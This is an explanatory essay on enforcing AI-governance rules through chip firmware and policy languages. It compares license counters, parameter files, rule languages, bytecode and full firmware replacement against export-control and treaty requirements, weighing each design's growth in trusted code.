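# Policy languages for rules enforced on AI chips, and the growth of the code that must be trusted

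## Rules enforced on AI chips and the code that must be trusted

Hardware-enabled governance is the idea of using the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) to enforce rules about AI. Developers of the most capable models need these chips in large numbers, and few companies design them, so a rule built into the chips would reach most of the parties that a regulator or a group of treaty states wants to bind. Such a rule might cap the number of chips that work together, keep a chip from running outside certain countries, or require its holder to renew a permission every few months. Some proposals would also let authorized parties change the rules after the chips have left the factory, because nobody knows what a treaty will require in ten years. Chips with changeable rules need additional code to read and apply rules that their designers never saw, and an error in that code can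 stop a rule from being enforced.

### What runs on an AI chip

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of a neural network's computation. Many accelerators grew out of graphics processors, and engineers still call them GPUs. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an engineering study for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Petrie and Aarne (2025) report that Nvidia's widely used H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit whole numbers. Training a leading model takes many thousands of such chips connected by a fast network. Each chip receives instructions from an ordinary computer, called the host, which the data center's operator controls.

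An accelerator contains arithmetic units and small control processors that customers never program. Nvidia reportedly puts between 10 and 40 of these processors on each GPU, and some of them run a management unit that can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. The code they run, called firmware, starts the chip, manages its memory and power, and handles requests from the host. A rule in the firmware therefore operates at a lower level than the owner's own software, which makes firmware an attractive place to enforce rules but also makes its bugs more serious.

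Manufacturers update a chip's firmware during its life and protect each update with a digital signature. The manufacturer uses a mathematical function to compute a short fingerprint of the new firmware, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The matching public key has been in the chip since it left the factory. The update travels by ordinary routes, and the chip owner's staff usually load it. In a process called secure boot, the chip recomputes the fingerprint when it starts, uses the public key to check it against the signature, and runs the firmware only if they match. The delivery route needs no protection, because any change to the file makes this check fail.

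Old firmware, however, still has a valid signature. It may contain a flaw that the manufacturer has since fixed, and an owner who found the flaw useful could load the old version again. Rollback protection prevents this. The chip stores a minimum version number in secure memory and refuses any older firmware. Neither signature checking nor rollback protection requires the owner to install updates.

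Secure boot is also vulnerable to fault attacks, in which someone with physical access to the chip disturbs it, for example through its power supply, so that it miscomputes. Petrie and Aarne warn that on a device without countermeasures, this can make the signature check wrongly pass, so the chip runs unauthorized firmware. One common defense is to repeat important steps and compare the results.

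A distant regulator cannot see what happens inside the chip, so it relies on attestation. The chip takes fingerprints of its firmware and configuration and signs them with a key kept in protected hardware. A remote party then compares the signed fingerprints with the values it expects. Passing this check is good evidence that the chip is genuine and has loaded a particular version of the code, but it gives no evidence about whether that version contains a bug.

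### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base (TCB) for a security property is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the property to hold. Suppose a chip's only rule is that it stops computing unless it has a license, which is a signed permission that expires. For the chip to stop on the right day, its clock must keep time, the code that reads the license must read it correctly, the signature check must reject forgeries, the date comparison must be correct, and the circuit that halts the accelerator must work. The TCB also includes secure boot, because without it the owner could replace the code that enforces the rule. It does not include the owner's model training program, because the license still expires on time if that program crashes.

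Suppose the authority wants to write its own rules and send them to the chip. A policy is a machine-readable rule, signed by an authority, that determines what the chip may do. The policy engine is the part of the chip or its firmware that reads the policy, evaluates it and enforces the result. The policy language is the format in which authorities write policies. It could be a record with a few fixed fields, such as an expiry date and a maximum number of chips, or it could be a programming language. With a programming language, the TCB must also include a parser to turn incoming bytes into structured data, an interpreter to carry out the instructions, probably a program checker to reject unsafe programs before they run, and helper functions that give a program the time or the number of connected chips.

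A policy format can be too limited or too expressive, where expressiveness is the range of rules it can state without a change to the policy engine. If a format has a field for an expiry date but none for cluster size, a treaty that limits cluster size has no effect on the chip until someone writes, audits, signs and distributes a new engine. A very expressive format can state almost any rule, but it adds code that can be attacked, and a flaw in that code may void the old rules along with the new ones. More expressiveness is worthwhile only until the added code becomes the easiest way around the rules.

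A small bug in a policy engine could disable a rule without any attack by the chip's owner. For example, an engine might count operations one by one in a 64-bit counter, which can hold values up to about 1.8 × 10^19. An H100 at full speed would fill the counter in roughly two and a half hours, and the count would then restart from zero. A policy meant to stop the chip at 10^20 operations, about fourteen hours of work, would never take effect, even if the limit itself were stored correctly.

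Chips of one model run the same firmware, so such a mistake would be present in all of them, and whoever found it on one chip could exploit it on a hundred thousand with almost no extra effort. Physical tampering takes time, equipment and some risk of discovery for each additional chip. Petrie and Aarne want protection against non-invasive attacks because those scale. They see a similar danger in locking chips with firmware that an adversary must obtain, because a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it and unlock all of the adversary's devices. A bug that misreads valid licenses would also affect every chip. If the chips fail closed, meaning that they block the workload whenever something goes wrong, the bug could idle a whole fleet at once. If they fail open and let the workload continue, it would quietly suspend the rule.

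### The flexHEG proposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a secure enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small auditable processor that monitors the chip and applies the rules. It would sit between the chip and the outside world, with access to the data and instructions that pass through. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to set and update the rules. If the guarantee processor did not install a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, it would block the chip. This deadline would give owners a reason to install updates, which signing the updates alone cannot do.

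The case for a separate processor rests largely on its trusted computing base (TCB). The processor can be smaller and simpler than the accelerator it monitors, and its designers can publish its design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets, which gives outsiders some chance of auditing it. But the study also calls for this processor to run general-purpose logic, check workloads itself, and perform cryptography, and each of these functions makes it harder to keep the processor small.

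The proposal delivers new rules as firmware updates. In an earlier version, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), the chip would accept an update only if k of n authorized parties, say five of seven, had signed it. A new rule may then mean new trusted code, which the signatories would have to examine each time. With a policy language, the rules could change while the firmware stays the same. Whether this reduces the total risk depends on how often the rules change and on whether the language's interpreter is sound enough not to need changes itself.

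### Owner, signatory and outsider

Three adversaries could try to turn such a system to their own ends, and they differ in the inputs they control.

The owner holds the chip, controls its power supply, temperature, network cables and host, and decides which files reach it and when. The owner also supplies every input that needs no signature: models, data, commands, and descriptions of what it is about to run. For example, in the procedure that Petrie and Aarne sketch for setting up an encrypted cluster, each guarantee processor parses a map of which devices may communicate with which. The owner would ordinarily draw that map, so trusted code has to process the owner's data even in a routine request. The owner cannot, however, produce an authority's signature. An enclosure that shows signs of tampering may deter owners who want to cheat without being noticed. Against owners who don't care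 who notices, only an enclosure that disables the chip when tampered with is of much use.

A signatory, whose signature counts toward approving policies, could use that power to get a harmful policy approved. The harm may be obvious from the policy itself, such as a rule that shuts down a rival's data centers. Petrie and colleagues warned in 2024 of users "being forced to install arbitrarily restrictive rule sets". They proposed a quorum and a permanent right to fall back on a minimal baseline ruleset. A quorum is much weaker protection when the co-signers do not understand what they are signing. In a rich language, a signatory might write a program that looks harmless to the co-signers but triggers a bug in the interpreter, giving the signatory powers over the chip that no quorum granted.

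The outsider controls only what it can send over a network, and has neither the chip nor the authority to sign for it. Its aim may be to steal a model or to stop someone else's chips from working. An outsider who breaks into the host gains most of the owner's powers except the physical ones, and one who steals enough signing keys can act as a quorum of signatories. A customer who rents computing time falls somewhere between outsider and owner, controlling the workload and little else.

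Code that handles a policy before the chip has verified its signatures is exposed to attack by the owner and by any outsider who can get a file to the chip. Code that runs only after verification is exposed mainly to the signatories, though the owner keeps some influence over it. An approved policy still uses measurements of the chip or its workload, such as elapsed time, and the owner controls the environment in which the chip takes them.

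### What is deployed in December 2026

The closest system in use is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool from Nvidia. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies that specialize in renting out AI computing, to use the tool so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. Providers install a software agent on their host computers, although TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* misleadingly called the requirement a hardware installation. The same article noted that Nvidia had disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties.

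The agent streams readings such as power, temperature and errors to a cloud service. Nvidia describes it as read-only and has released its source code. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two newest GPU generations it supports, the agent also collects attestation evidence signed by the chip. A remote Nvidia service compares this evidence with reference values, daily or on demand. The agent monitors Hopper chips, such as the H100, but does not collect attestation evidence from them, so the count of 100,000 GPUs may include many whose integrity it cannot confirm.

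Evidence of location is weaker still. Before the tool's release, TechInformed, relaying a Reuters report, described estimating the country in which a chip is running, partly from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. A quick reply limits how far away the responding machine can be, but a slow one proves little, because an owner can add delay. Location also doesn't show who is using the chip, which is part of the reason the US Commerce Department issued remote-access rules in November 2026. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that these rules require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement.

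Fleet Intelligence does not apply a policy on the chip or stop a workload. When Nvidia first described the service, it wrote that the software "cannot modify GPU configurations or underlying operations" and that its GPUs have no kill switches. No public document shows an AI chip in service that runs a programmable governance policy. The evidence that no such chip is in service is limited, because it comes mostly from Nvidia, predates the service's general release, and does not cover other makers' chips.

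FlexHEG has little in production either. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues described a prototype at under $5,000 per unit as a starting point that was not meant to meet their security requirements in full. In 2025 they conceded that early versions may have to compromise on security and on the sophistication of the rules. Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment at scale by 2027, but they roughly estimate that hardware built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer begins work until the new chips displace the old ones at the frontier. If a manufacturer began in December 2026, its new chips would displace the old ones between 2030 and 2034. Retrofitted parts or new firmware for existing chips could arrive sooner, but would give weaker protection against an owner willing to physically tamper with the hardware.

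## What treaty and export-control rules would ask of a policy language

How expressive a policy language needs to be depends on the rules it has to express. So far, governments have mostly regulated the sale of AI chips. An official applies those rules once, before the chip leaves the country. Rules about a chip's use have to be enforced every day afterwards, and only these could need a policy engine.

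### Rules about the sale

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required exporters to get a license to ship the most powerful AI chips to China. The original rule covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. The score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, so the H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a slower link that put it outside the rule. In October 2023 the department dropped the condition on link speed and extended the rule to lower-scoring chips with enough performance per square millimeter.

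A further rule, in January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The article reports that the department approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million the companies had sought.

None of these rules requires the chip to do anything, because an official can read its speed, link rate and area from a data sheet, and these stay the same after the sale. But a policy format with fixed fields could quickly become outdated. Within a year, regulators had changed the quantities they measured as well as the limits, so a record with fields fixed for the 2022 rule would have had no place for performance per square millimeter.

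Some conditions of sale still apply after the sale. Nvidia told reporters that the H200 approvals came with strict conditions, and CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes a company plan to check customers' sites after delivery. A condition on where a chip stays or who works with it is already a rule about use.

### Location checks and start-up licenses

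In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, announced a bill that would have regulators write rules for tracking exported chips, to confirm that they were where their export licenses allowed, and for stopping a chip from starting up without a valid license. The start-up rule is a policy in the full sense, because the chip itself would enforce it.

The Republican congressman Bill Huizenga sponsored the Chip Security Act that same month, with Foster among the cosponsors, but it included only the tracking half. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June Huizenga offered a revised text for the annual defense bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment would give the Commerce Department a year to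 require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-center AI chips that could reliably show whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination.

The department could accept any of several mechanisms, most of which involve no code on the chip. Inspectors could periodically count the chips on site, or a US-headquartered company that controls the chips could attest that none is missing. A chip could also use software or firmware to exchange signals with a trusted server at a known location. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence or any location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal experience, argues that periodic inspections give owners time to move incriminating equipment, and that inspectors should arrive unannounced, as they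 do at nuclear sites. An owner could likewise prepare for location signals that are sent at predictable times.

Even for this modest rule, a policy would need separate results for a confirmed location, an unconfirmed one and a suspected attack. The department could require companies to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, after a reasonable time for repairs, and whenever someone finds evidence of tampering. With only two results, the engine would have to either treat every network outage as smuggling or ignore a smuggler who disconnects a chip. The policy would also need a list of forbidden countries that the authority can change, since the Secretary of Commerce may add others to those under a US arms embargo. It might need several versions too, since the requirements may differ by region and by company.

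The amendment also bears on the risks of trusted code. When the department later assesses stronger mechanisms, it would have to study whether each method might introduce new vulnerabilities into the chips and estimate what it would cost someone to defeat the method at scale.

The industry and the mandates' sponsors disagree about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster claims that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the mandates were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. He says they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Nvidia's later decision to impose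 Fleet Intelligence on some overseas customers is better evidence that at least a loose form of tracking works.

In early December 2026 it was still unclear whether the bill would become law. The House passed its defense bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Güngör, *US House passes 2027 defense authorization bill*, 2026), but in mid-November negotiators were still discussing whether the final law would include the chip measure. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass as high as 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). Even if Congress acts at once, the basic mechanisms could come as late as December 2027. Rehman calculates that stronger ones might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

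Another pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority to regulate Chinese firms that rent chips in foreign data centers instead of buying them, according to a Reuters article in The Standard. Such a rule depends mainly on who the customer is, which no sensor on a chip can measure.

### Compute thresholds and treaty limits

Laws about AI models often use the number of operations used in training as a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 and counts later fine-tuning.

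Neither law forbids crossing the threshold. A developer who crosses it takes on duties, such as notifying the European Commission or publishing a safety framework, and in Europe may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the count. A chip that halted at 10^25 operations would therefore enforce a rule that no legislature has passed. A chip could more usefully supply a signed count as evidence. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer with its own data center might use all of it for one large training run while claiming to devote 80% to serving users and 20% to training, or might present one long run as several unrelated ones.

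Treaty proposals go further. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and confine any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to monitored facilities. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third part of the flexHEG study, distinguishes verification-based agreements, in which states use the chips to check claims about what a developer has done, from ruleset-based ones, in which the chips block forbidden work. A badly written rule is less dangerous in a verification-based agreement, because a policy engine that only reports can make a mistake without stopping anyone's computer.

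A treaty might also require developers to have a model evaluated before they train it further or release it. A chip can't judge whether an evaluation was thorough, but it could check a certificate that an approved evaluator had signed for a model with a particular fingerprint. Any further training would change the fingerprint, so the developer would need a new certificate or some record that the altered model descends from the approved one.

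The table lists the operations a chip would need to apply each rule about use without a human decision. These operations are inferences from the rules, because the legal texts leave such details to regulators.

| Rule | Measurements needed | Operations needed | Memory between evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up license (Foster's proposal) | Time; signed license | Signature check; comparison of dates | Last license accepted |
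| Location check (Chip Security Act) | Reply times to trusted servers | Arithmetic; comparison; set membership (countries) | Time of last confirmed location |
| Limit on renting (Remote Access Security Act) | Customer's identity, supplied by the cloud provider | Set membership | List of customers |
| Cap on cluster size (draft treaty) | Identities of connected chips | Counting distinct chips; comparison | Chips already seen during the run |
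| Training-compute threshold (EU, California, draft treaty) | Operations on every contributing chip; sources of incoming data | Arithmetic across chips; comparison | Log of all sources, kept with the model from run to run |
| Evaluation before further training or release | Model's fingerprint; signed certificate | Signature check; set membership | List of approved fingerprints |
| Ban on a kind of workload | Code executed; data moved; power drawn | Classification | Usage logs, for rechecking later |

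### Counting operations across many chips

The training-compute threshold is the hardest of these rules to state precisely, because each chip performs only a small share of a large run and needs figures from the others. The obvious method, passing a running total from chip to chip, gives wrong answers.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 operations instead of 3,000 because it counts its own work twice. Two chips that swapped totals after every step and added them would double their counts each time, and after 30 swaps the counts would be about a billion times too high. Keeping the larger of the two totals avoids this double counting, but it undercounts when chips work separately. If A performs 2,000 operations, B independently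 performs 1,000, and chip C combines their results, C would record 2,000 operations instead of 3,000.

In Petrie and Aarne's solution, each chip passes on a log with a separate operation count for every source. At the start, the operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory, and the chip's guarantee processor picks a new identifier with a count of zero. Every message to another chip then begins with the sender's whole log. The receiver adds any source missing from its own log and, for sources in both, keeps the higher count. The total number of operations behind a chip's data is the sum of the counts in its log. In the example, B returns a log with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. Chip A's own entry stays at 2,000, and the sum is 3,000 however often the same log arrives.

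Each entry takes about 28 bytes, 16 for the identifier and 12 for the count, so a million sources need roughly 30 megabytes. Twelve bytes can hold numbers up to about 8 × 10^28, enough for any threshold now in law. Petrie and Aarne consider the extra traffic insignificant because accelerators typically send one another gigabytes. The log adds 3% to a one-gigabyte message, but it would quadruple the traffic for a ten-megabyte message. Petrie and Aarne suggest that intermediate nodes could summarize groups of chips, but the groups would have to stay separate or the double counting would return. Merging two full logs also takes up to a million lookups and comparisons in trusted code.

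A chip can also keep computing while it sends a message, so the data may include work done after the log was sent. To prevent this, the sender adds a margin to its own count in advance and stops the transmission if the extra work exceeds that margin. Receivers keep the highest count from each source and never add its counts together, so the margin causes only a fixed error.

Data from outside the cluster is a larger loophole. An owner could stop just below the limit, save the half-trained model, and load it into a "new" run disguised as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne propose recording a fingerprint of all incoming data and requiring either an auditor's statement that the data is what the owner claims or proof that it has existed for some time. They estimate that with a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 in successive runs would take at least 30 months,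 so the rule would slow evasion but not prevent it.

The total is also only as accurate as each chip's count of its own work. Petrie and Aarne propose taking this count from built-in performance counters, the code the chip executes, or an estimate based on its power use. The log adds up these figures without double counting, but it cannot correct power readings that an owner has tampered with.

### Four ways of checking a workload

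Counting operations does not reveal what the operations were for. Petrie and Aarne describe four approaches to rules that depend on the kind of work.

With transparent logging, the chip takes snapshots of its memory at random moments and stores their fingerprints in secure hardware. The developer later gives an auditor the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. The trusted code on the chip can stay small because people interpret the snapshots. Auditing takes many hours of skilled work and exposes trade secrets, though regulators could delay opening the logs or read them only after an incident.

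Automated scanning tries to classify a workload from outward signs such as power consumption, memory use and communication patterns between chips, without changing the developer's software. It will sometimes misjudge honest developers, who may not want to reveal their true workload to clear themselves. An adversary who doesn't mind being caught can keep adjusting a forbidden workload until it passes. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a large language model running locally could examine the logs for disguised work. If its output could block a workload, the model would become part of the trusted computing base, and auditors can't check billions of learned parameters the way they can check a comparison of dates.

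A developer could also declare the computation as a set of basic steps, such as multiplying two matrices or sending a block of data to another chip. The developer could declare all the steps beforehand or each one as the work proceeds. The guarantee processor can redo a random portion of each calculation and compare the results. The owner writes these declarations and no authority signs them, so the owner can use them to attack the code that parses them. At about 10 kilobytes per second from each chip, a million chips would produce 10 gigabytes of declarations per second. That is more than one solid-state drive can record, so the chips would have to share the checking.

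In framework-based verification, developers could use the chips only through approved software. This software would either lack the functions needed for forbidden work or require facts such as a model's size before starting. This approach makes checking easy and gives few false alarms, but the whole framework becomes trusted code. Petrie and Aarne warn that adapting a popular tool such as PyTorch would bring in vulnerabilities from code that its programmers never meant to be secure.

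They recommend focusing research mainly on step-by-step declarations and estimate that a description language and the means to check it would take about 20 person-years. That language would describe workloads, whereas a policy language states which are allowed, so a chip could need an elaborate description language but only a very simple policy language.

### A richer language or richer measurements

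For most rules in the table, the policy is short. Once the chip has a trustworthy count of the operations used to produce a model, a compute cap is one comparison, and a record with a single number could state it. The code that produces the count is long, but it could be permanent firmware that experts audit once, so each new policy would not need its own version.

Richer measurements also add trusted code, such as the log merger and the declaration checker. Keeping this code in the firmware prevents signatories from altering it through an ordinary policy, whereas a general programming language would let them introduce new logic with every policy.

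A treaty might need a policy language that can combine measurements. It could cap training at 10^26 operations unless an evaluator has certified the model, and apply the cap only to clusters above a certain size. This rule requires "and", "or" and "not", but no loops. The case for a full programming language is strongest when a future rule depends on a new quantity that a program could calculate from existing measurements. For example, a treaty might count operations in reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, at twice the weight of others. A program could apply this formula if the chip already reported those operations separately. Otherwise, no policy language could apply it until the firmware changed.

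Negotiators could also settle for a cruder rule that the chip can check easily. Sixteen H100s running nonstop at their top 8-bit speed would need about a year to perform 10^24 operations, so limiting both cluster size and running time puts a ceiling on training compute without a log. This ceiling would overstate the work that most owners do, since real training runs fall well short of top speed, and the outside-data loophole would remain.

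### Words that no policy can encode

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, as Rehman quotes it, would require security mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's June text instead ties the requirement to the recommendations of the Commerce Department's study. What is practicable depends on costs, the state of engineering and how much inconvenience officials are willing to impose. A chip has no measurements of these, and a more expressive policy language would not provide them.

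The same text covers products "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those on the control list, accepts mechanisms that give "significant confidence", and allows a waiver if the requirements place an "undue burden" on US competitiveness. Officials have to make these judgments, and lawyers may contest them. Officials can replace some of the judgments with numbers. For example, the "reasonable time" for repairing a location mechanism might be set at 14 days, but that limit would apply equally to a chip in a flooded data center and one in a smuggler's warehouse.

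For other judgments, an official could weigh the case and issue a signed license. The chip would then check only the license's signature and date. A waiver could work the same way, as a signed exception to a rule already in force. Anyone who holds the key that signs exceptions can set the rule aside, so the authority would need to guard that key at least as carefully as the key that signs policies.

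## From license counters to programmable policy engines

A chip that checks signed licenses already contains a small policy engine, because each license is a policy containing a few numbers. Designers can make the policy language more expressive in stages, from licenses to a signed file of settings, then to rules that combine measurements, then to short programs, and finally to replacing the whole firmware. To compare these designs, suppose an authority wants chips to run for 90 days per license, in clusters of at most 1,024 chips unless the owner has registered the training run. The numbers are illustrative, but 1,024 H100s at top speed could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 8-bit operations in 90 days, so the rule would still let owners train a very large model without registering the run.

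### License counters

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a license counter that manufacturers might add to existing chips with a firmware update. He calls the scheme offline licensing. The authority signs a small file that contains an allowance in clock cycles, the identity of one chip and a license number. The owner can deliver the file by any route, and the chip then does the following:

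1. After secure boot, or when the previous allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for an unused license.
2. It checks that the license names this chip, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (a negative number fails), and that the signature matches the authority's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. It records the license number in secure memory and adds the allowance to a meter.
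4. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip stops and looks for another license.

If the chip finds no valid license, it reports an error and does no work. The new trusted code consists of these checks, the meter, the write to secure memory and the mechanism that stops the chip. The firmware may be able to reuse the signature check from secure boot. Petrie guesses that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, though he had no access to the chips' internal designs.

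Under this design, the authority's rule becomes:

```
chip:            4C-71-09
license number:  12
allowance:       13,200,000,000,000,000 cycles
```

At 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for these chips, the allowance lasts about 90 days. An owner who ran the chip at half that speed would get about 180 days. The cluster limit and the exemption for registered runs are gone. Officials could still refuse licenses to applicants who described too large a cluster, but they would have to trust the description or send inspectors.

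Restarts also use up licenses, because in this design a chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. The safest place to record used licenses is one-time-programmable memory, where a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. Twenty licenses would cover five years of uninterrupted running, but a chip that restarted every week would need about 260. For chips without enough secure memory, Petrie suggests that the chip generate a request containing random data at each start. The authority would sign that particular request, so the chip would not need to keep a record of old licenses.

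Other versions count different units. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licenses that unlock a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a budget of arithmetic operations and identifies forged licenses as a key risk. The authority cannot change the chosen unit without new firmware.

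A license counter can also be made entirely of circuits. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, which the owner forwards to the authority. The authority signs a license that works only for that nonce. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its own allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and drops by one with each operation the block permits. Whenever the allowance is zero, the block stops the small part of the chip's work that it controls, such as directing packets of data left or right.

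A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Someone tampering with the chip would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. But a logic error in the block's design would appear in every copy, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs on one chip, including some that use no cryptography.

This design keeps the chip's part simple but gives the authority a lot of work. Petrie calculates that with a million chips, 1,000 blocks per chip and two licenses per block per day, the authority would have to sign about 23,000 licenses per second. With 90-day licenses the rate would fall to about 130 per second, plus replacements after restarts. The authority's public key is also part of the chip's wiring, so the chip can never accept a new authority's key.

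### Files of parameters

A signed parameter file holds the numbers that the designers expected to change:

```
version:            7
license_term_days:  90
max_cluster_chips:  1024
```

When the file arrives, the chip checks the signatures and confirms that the version is newer than the last one it accepted and that each value lies within a permitted range. It then copies the values into protected memory, where the enforcement code compares them with its measurements. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changes within a set range could need fewer signatures than a full system update.

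Measuring the size of a cluster takes much more code than reading three numbers. Petrie and Aarne's protocol for encrypted clusters would provide a way to do it. Each guarantee processor encrypts its chip's outgoing data and gives the key only to approved chips on a declared map, so the engine could count the chips on the map and withhold the key if there were more than 1,024. Petrie and colleagues add that traffic out of the cluster has to be slow enough to stop the owner from joining several clusters into one. The engine therefore also has to measure and limit that traffic.

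The file has no place for the exemption unless its designers planned for registration. The authority could work around this by signing a separate file, with a limit of perhaps 20,000, for the chips of any owner who registers a run. But those chips could then run any other large job, registered or not.

### Rules without loops

A rule language lets the authority combine measurements in ways the designers did not plan:

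```
allow if license.age_days <= 90
     and (cluster.chips <= 1024 or run.registered)
```

Once the chip has checked the signatures, its parser turns the rule into a tree of comparisons joined by "and", "or" and "not". A checker confirms that each name refers to a measurement the chip can make and that the rule compares numbers with numbers. The chip stores the tree, and an evaluator fetches the measurements and works through it whenever the cluster or the job changes, and at regular intervals in between. If the result is false, the chip stops the workload. The evaluator visits each part of the tree at most once, so the designers can work out in advance how long the longest permitted rule will take. The parser, the checker, the evaluator and the code that fetches the measurements all become part of the TCB.

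The whole example now fits into one rule, although evaluating `run.registered` takes a lot of work. Petrie and colleagues suggest that authorities could sign their approval of a specific training run, but the chip still has to recognize that run. A certificate that lists chips and dates is easy to check, but the owner could use the same chips on the same dates for a different job. A certificate with a fingerprint of the declared computation would be harder to misuse, but it would depend on unfinished tools for describing workloads.

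The measurement `cluster.chips` also gives only the current size of the cluster, so an owner could train a model on 1,024 chips, then move it to another 1,024 and continue training. To prevent this, the authority would need to count every chip that had contributed to the model. If the firmware provides only a list of those chips, a language without loops cannot count them.

### Checked bytecode

A program could do the counting. The operation log from Petrie and Aarne's scheme has an entry for every chip that contributed to a piece of data, along with entries for data from outside. In a programming language the rule might look like this, before a compiler turns it into bytecode:

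```
n = 0
for each log entry, up to 100,000 entries:
    if the entry is a chip: n = n + 1
    if n > 1024: leave the loop
if n <= 1024 and entries remain unread: stop the workload
if license.age_days > 90: stop the workload
if n > 1024 and not run.registered: stop the workload
allow
```

The chip verifies the signatures and passes the bytecode to a program checker. The checker examines the paths the program could take and rejects it unless every memory access stays within the program's own area, every call goes to a permitted helper function, and every loop has a fixed limit. An interpreter then runs the program, which calls helper functions for the log, the license and the registration certificate, and the engine acts on the result. All of this code belongs to the TCB. In Linux, the checker alone for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the operating system's core, has more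 than 20,000 lines.

The limit of 100,000 entries keeps the loop from running indefinitely, but it could also block the workload of an honest owner with an unusually long log. A subtler problem is that each chip in Petrie and Aarne's scheme picks a new identifier whenever it restarts, so a chip that restarts during a run appears in the log twice. A run on 1,000 chips would exceed the limit after 25 restarts. A program cannot correct this unless the log also contains a permanent identity for each chip, which would require changing the firmware.

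Bytecode would also be harder for the signatories to review before approving it. They can read the two-line rule from the previous design and see what it permits, but bytecode is a list of machine-like instructions, so they would have to trust the compiler or check its output.

### Replacing the firmware

In the flexHEG proposal, new rules arrive as a complete firmware file. The chip checks the signatures, stores the file, restarts, and runs secure boot before recording the new minimum version. The 90-day rule is then ordinary compiled code that can use everything the hardware can measure, so no part of the rule is left out because a format can't express it.

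This design needs no rule parser, program checker or interpreter, so its TCB at any one time may be smaller than a bytecode engine's. But every update could change anything, including the code that checks signatures on future updates, so reviewers have to consider all of it.

Owners could also ignore an update, so Petrie and Aarne would have each license specify the oldest firmware version that may run. With 90-day licenses, an owner could still postpone a new rule for up to 90 days. Shorter licenses would speed up changes but give the owner more work.

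### New rules every ten minutes

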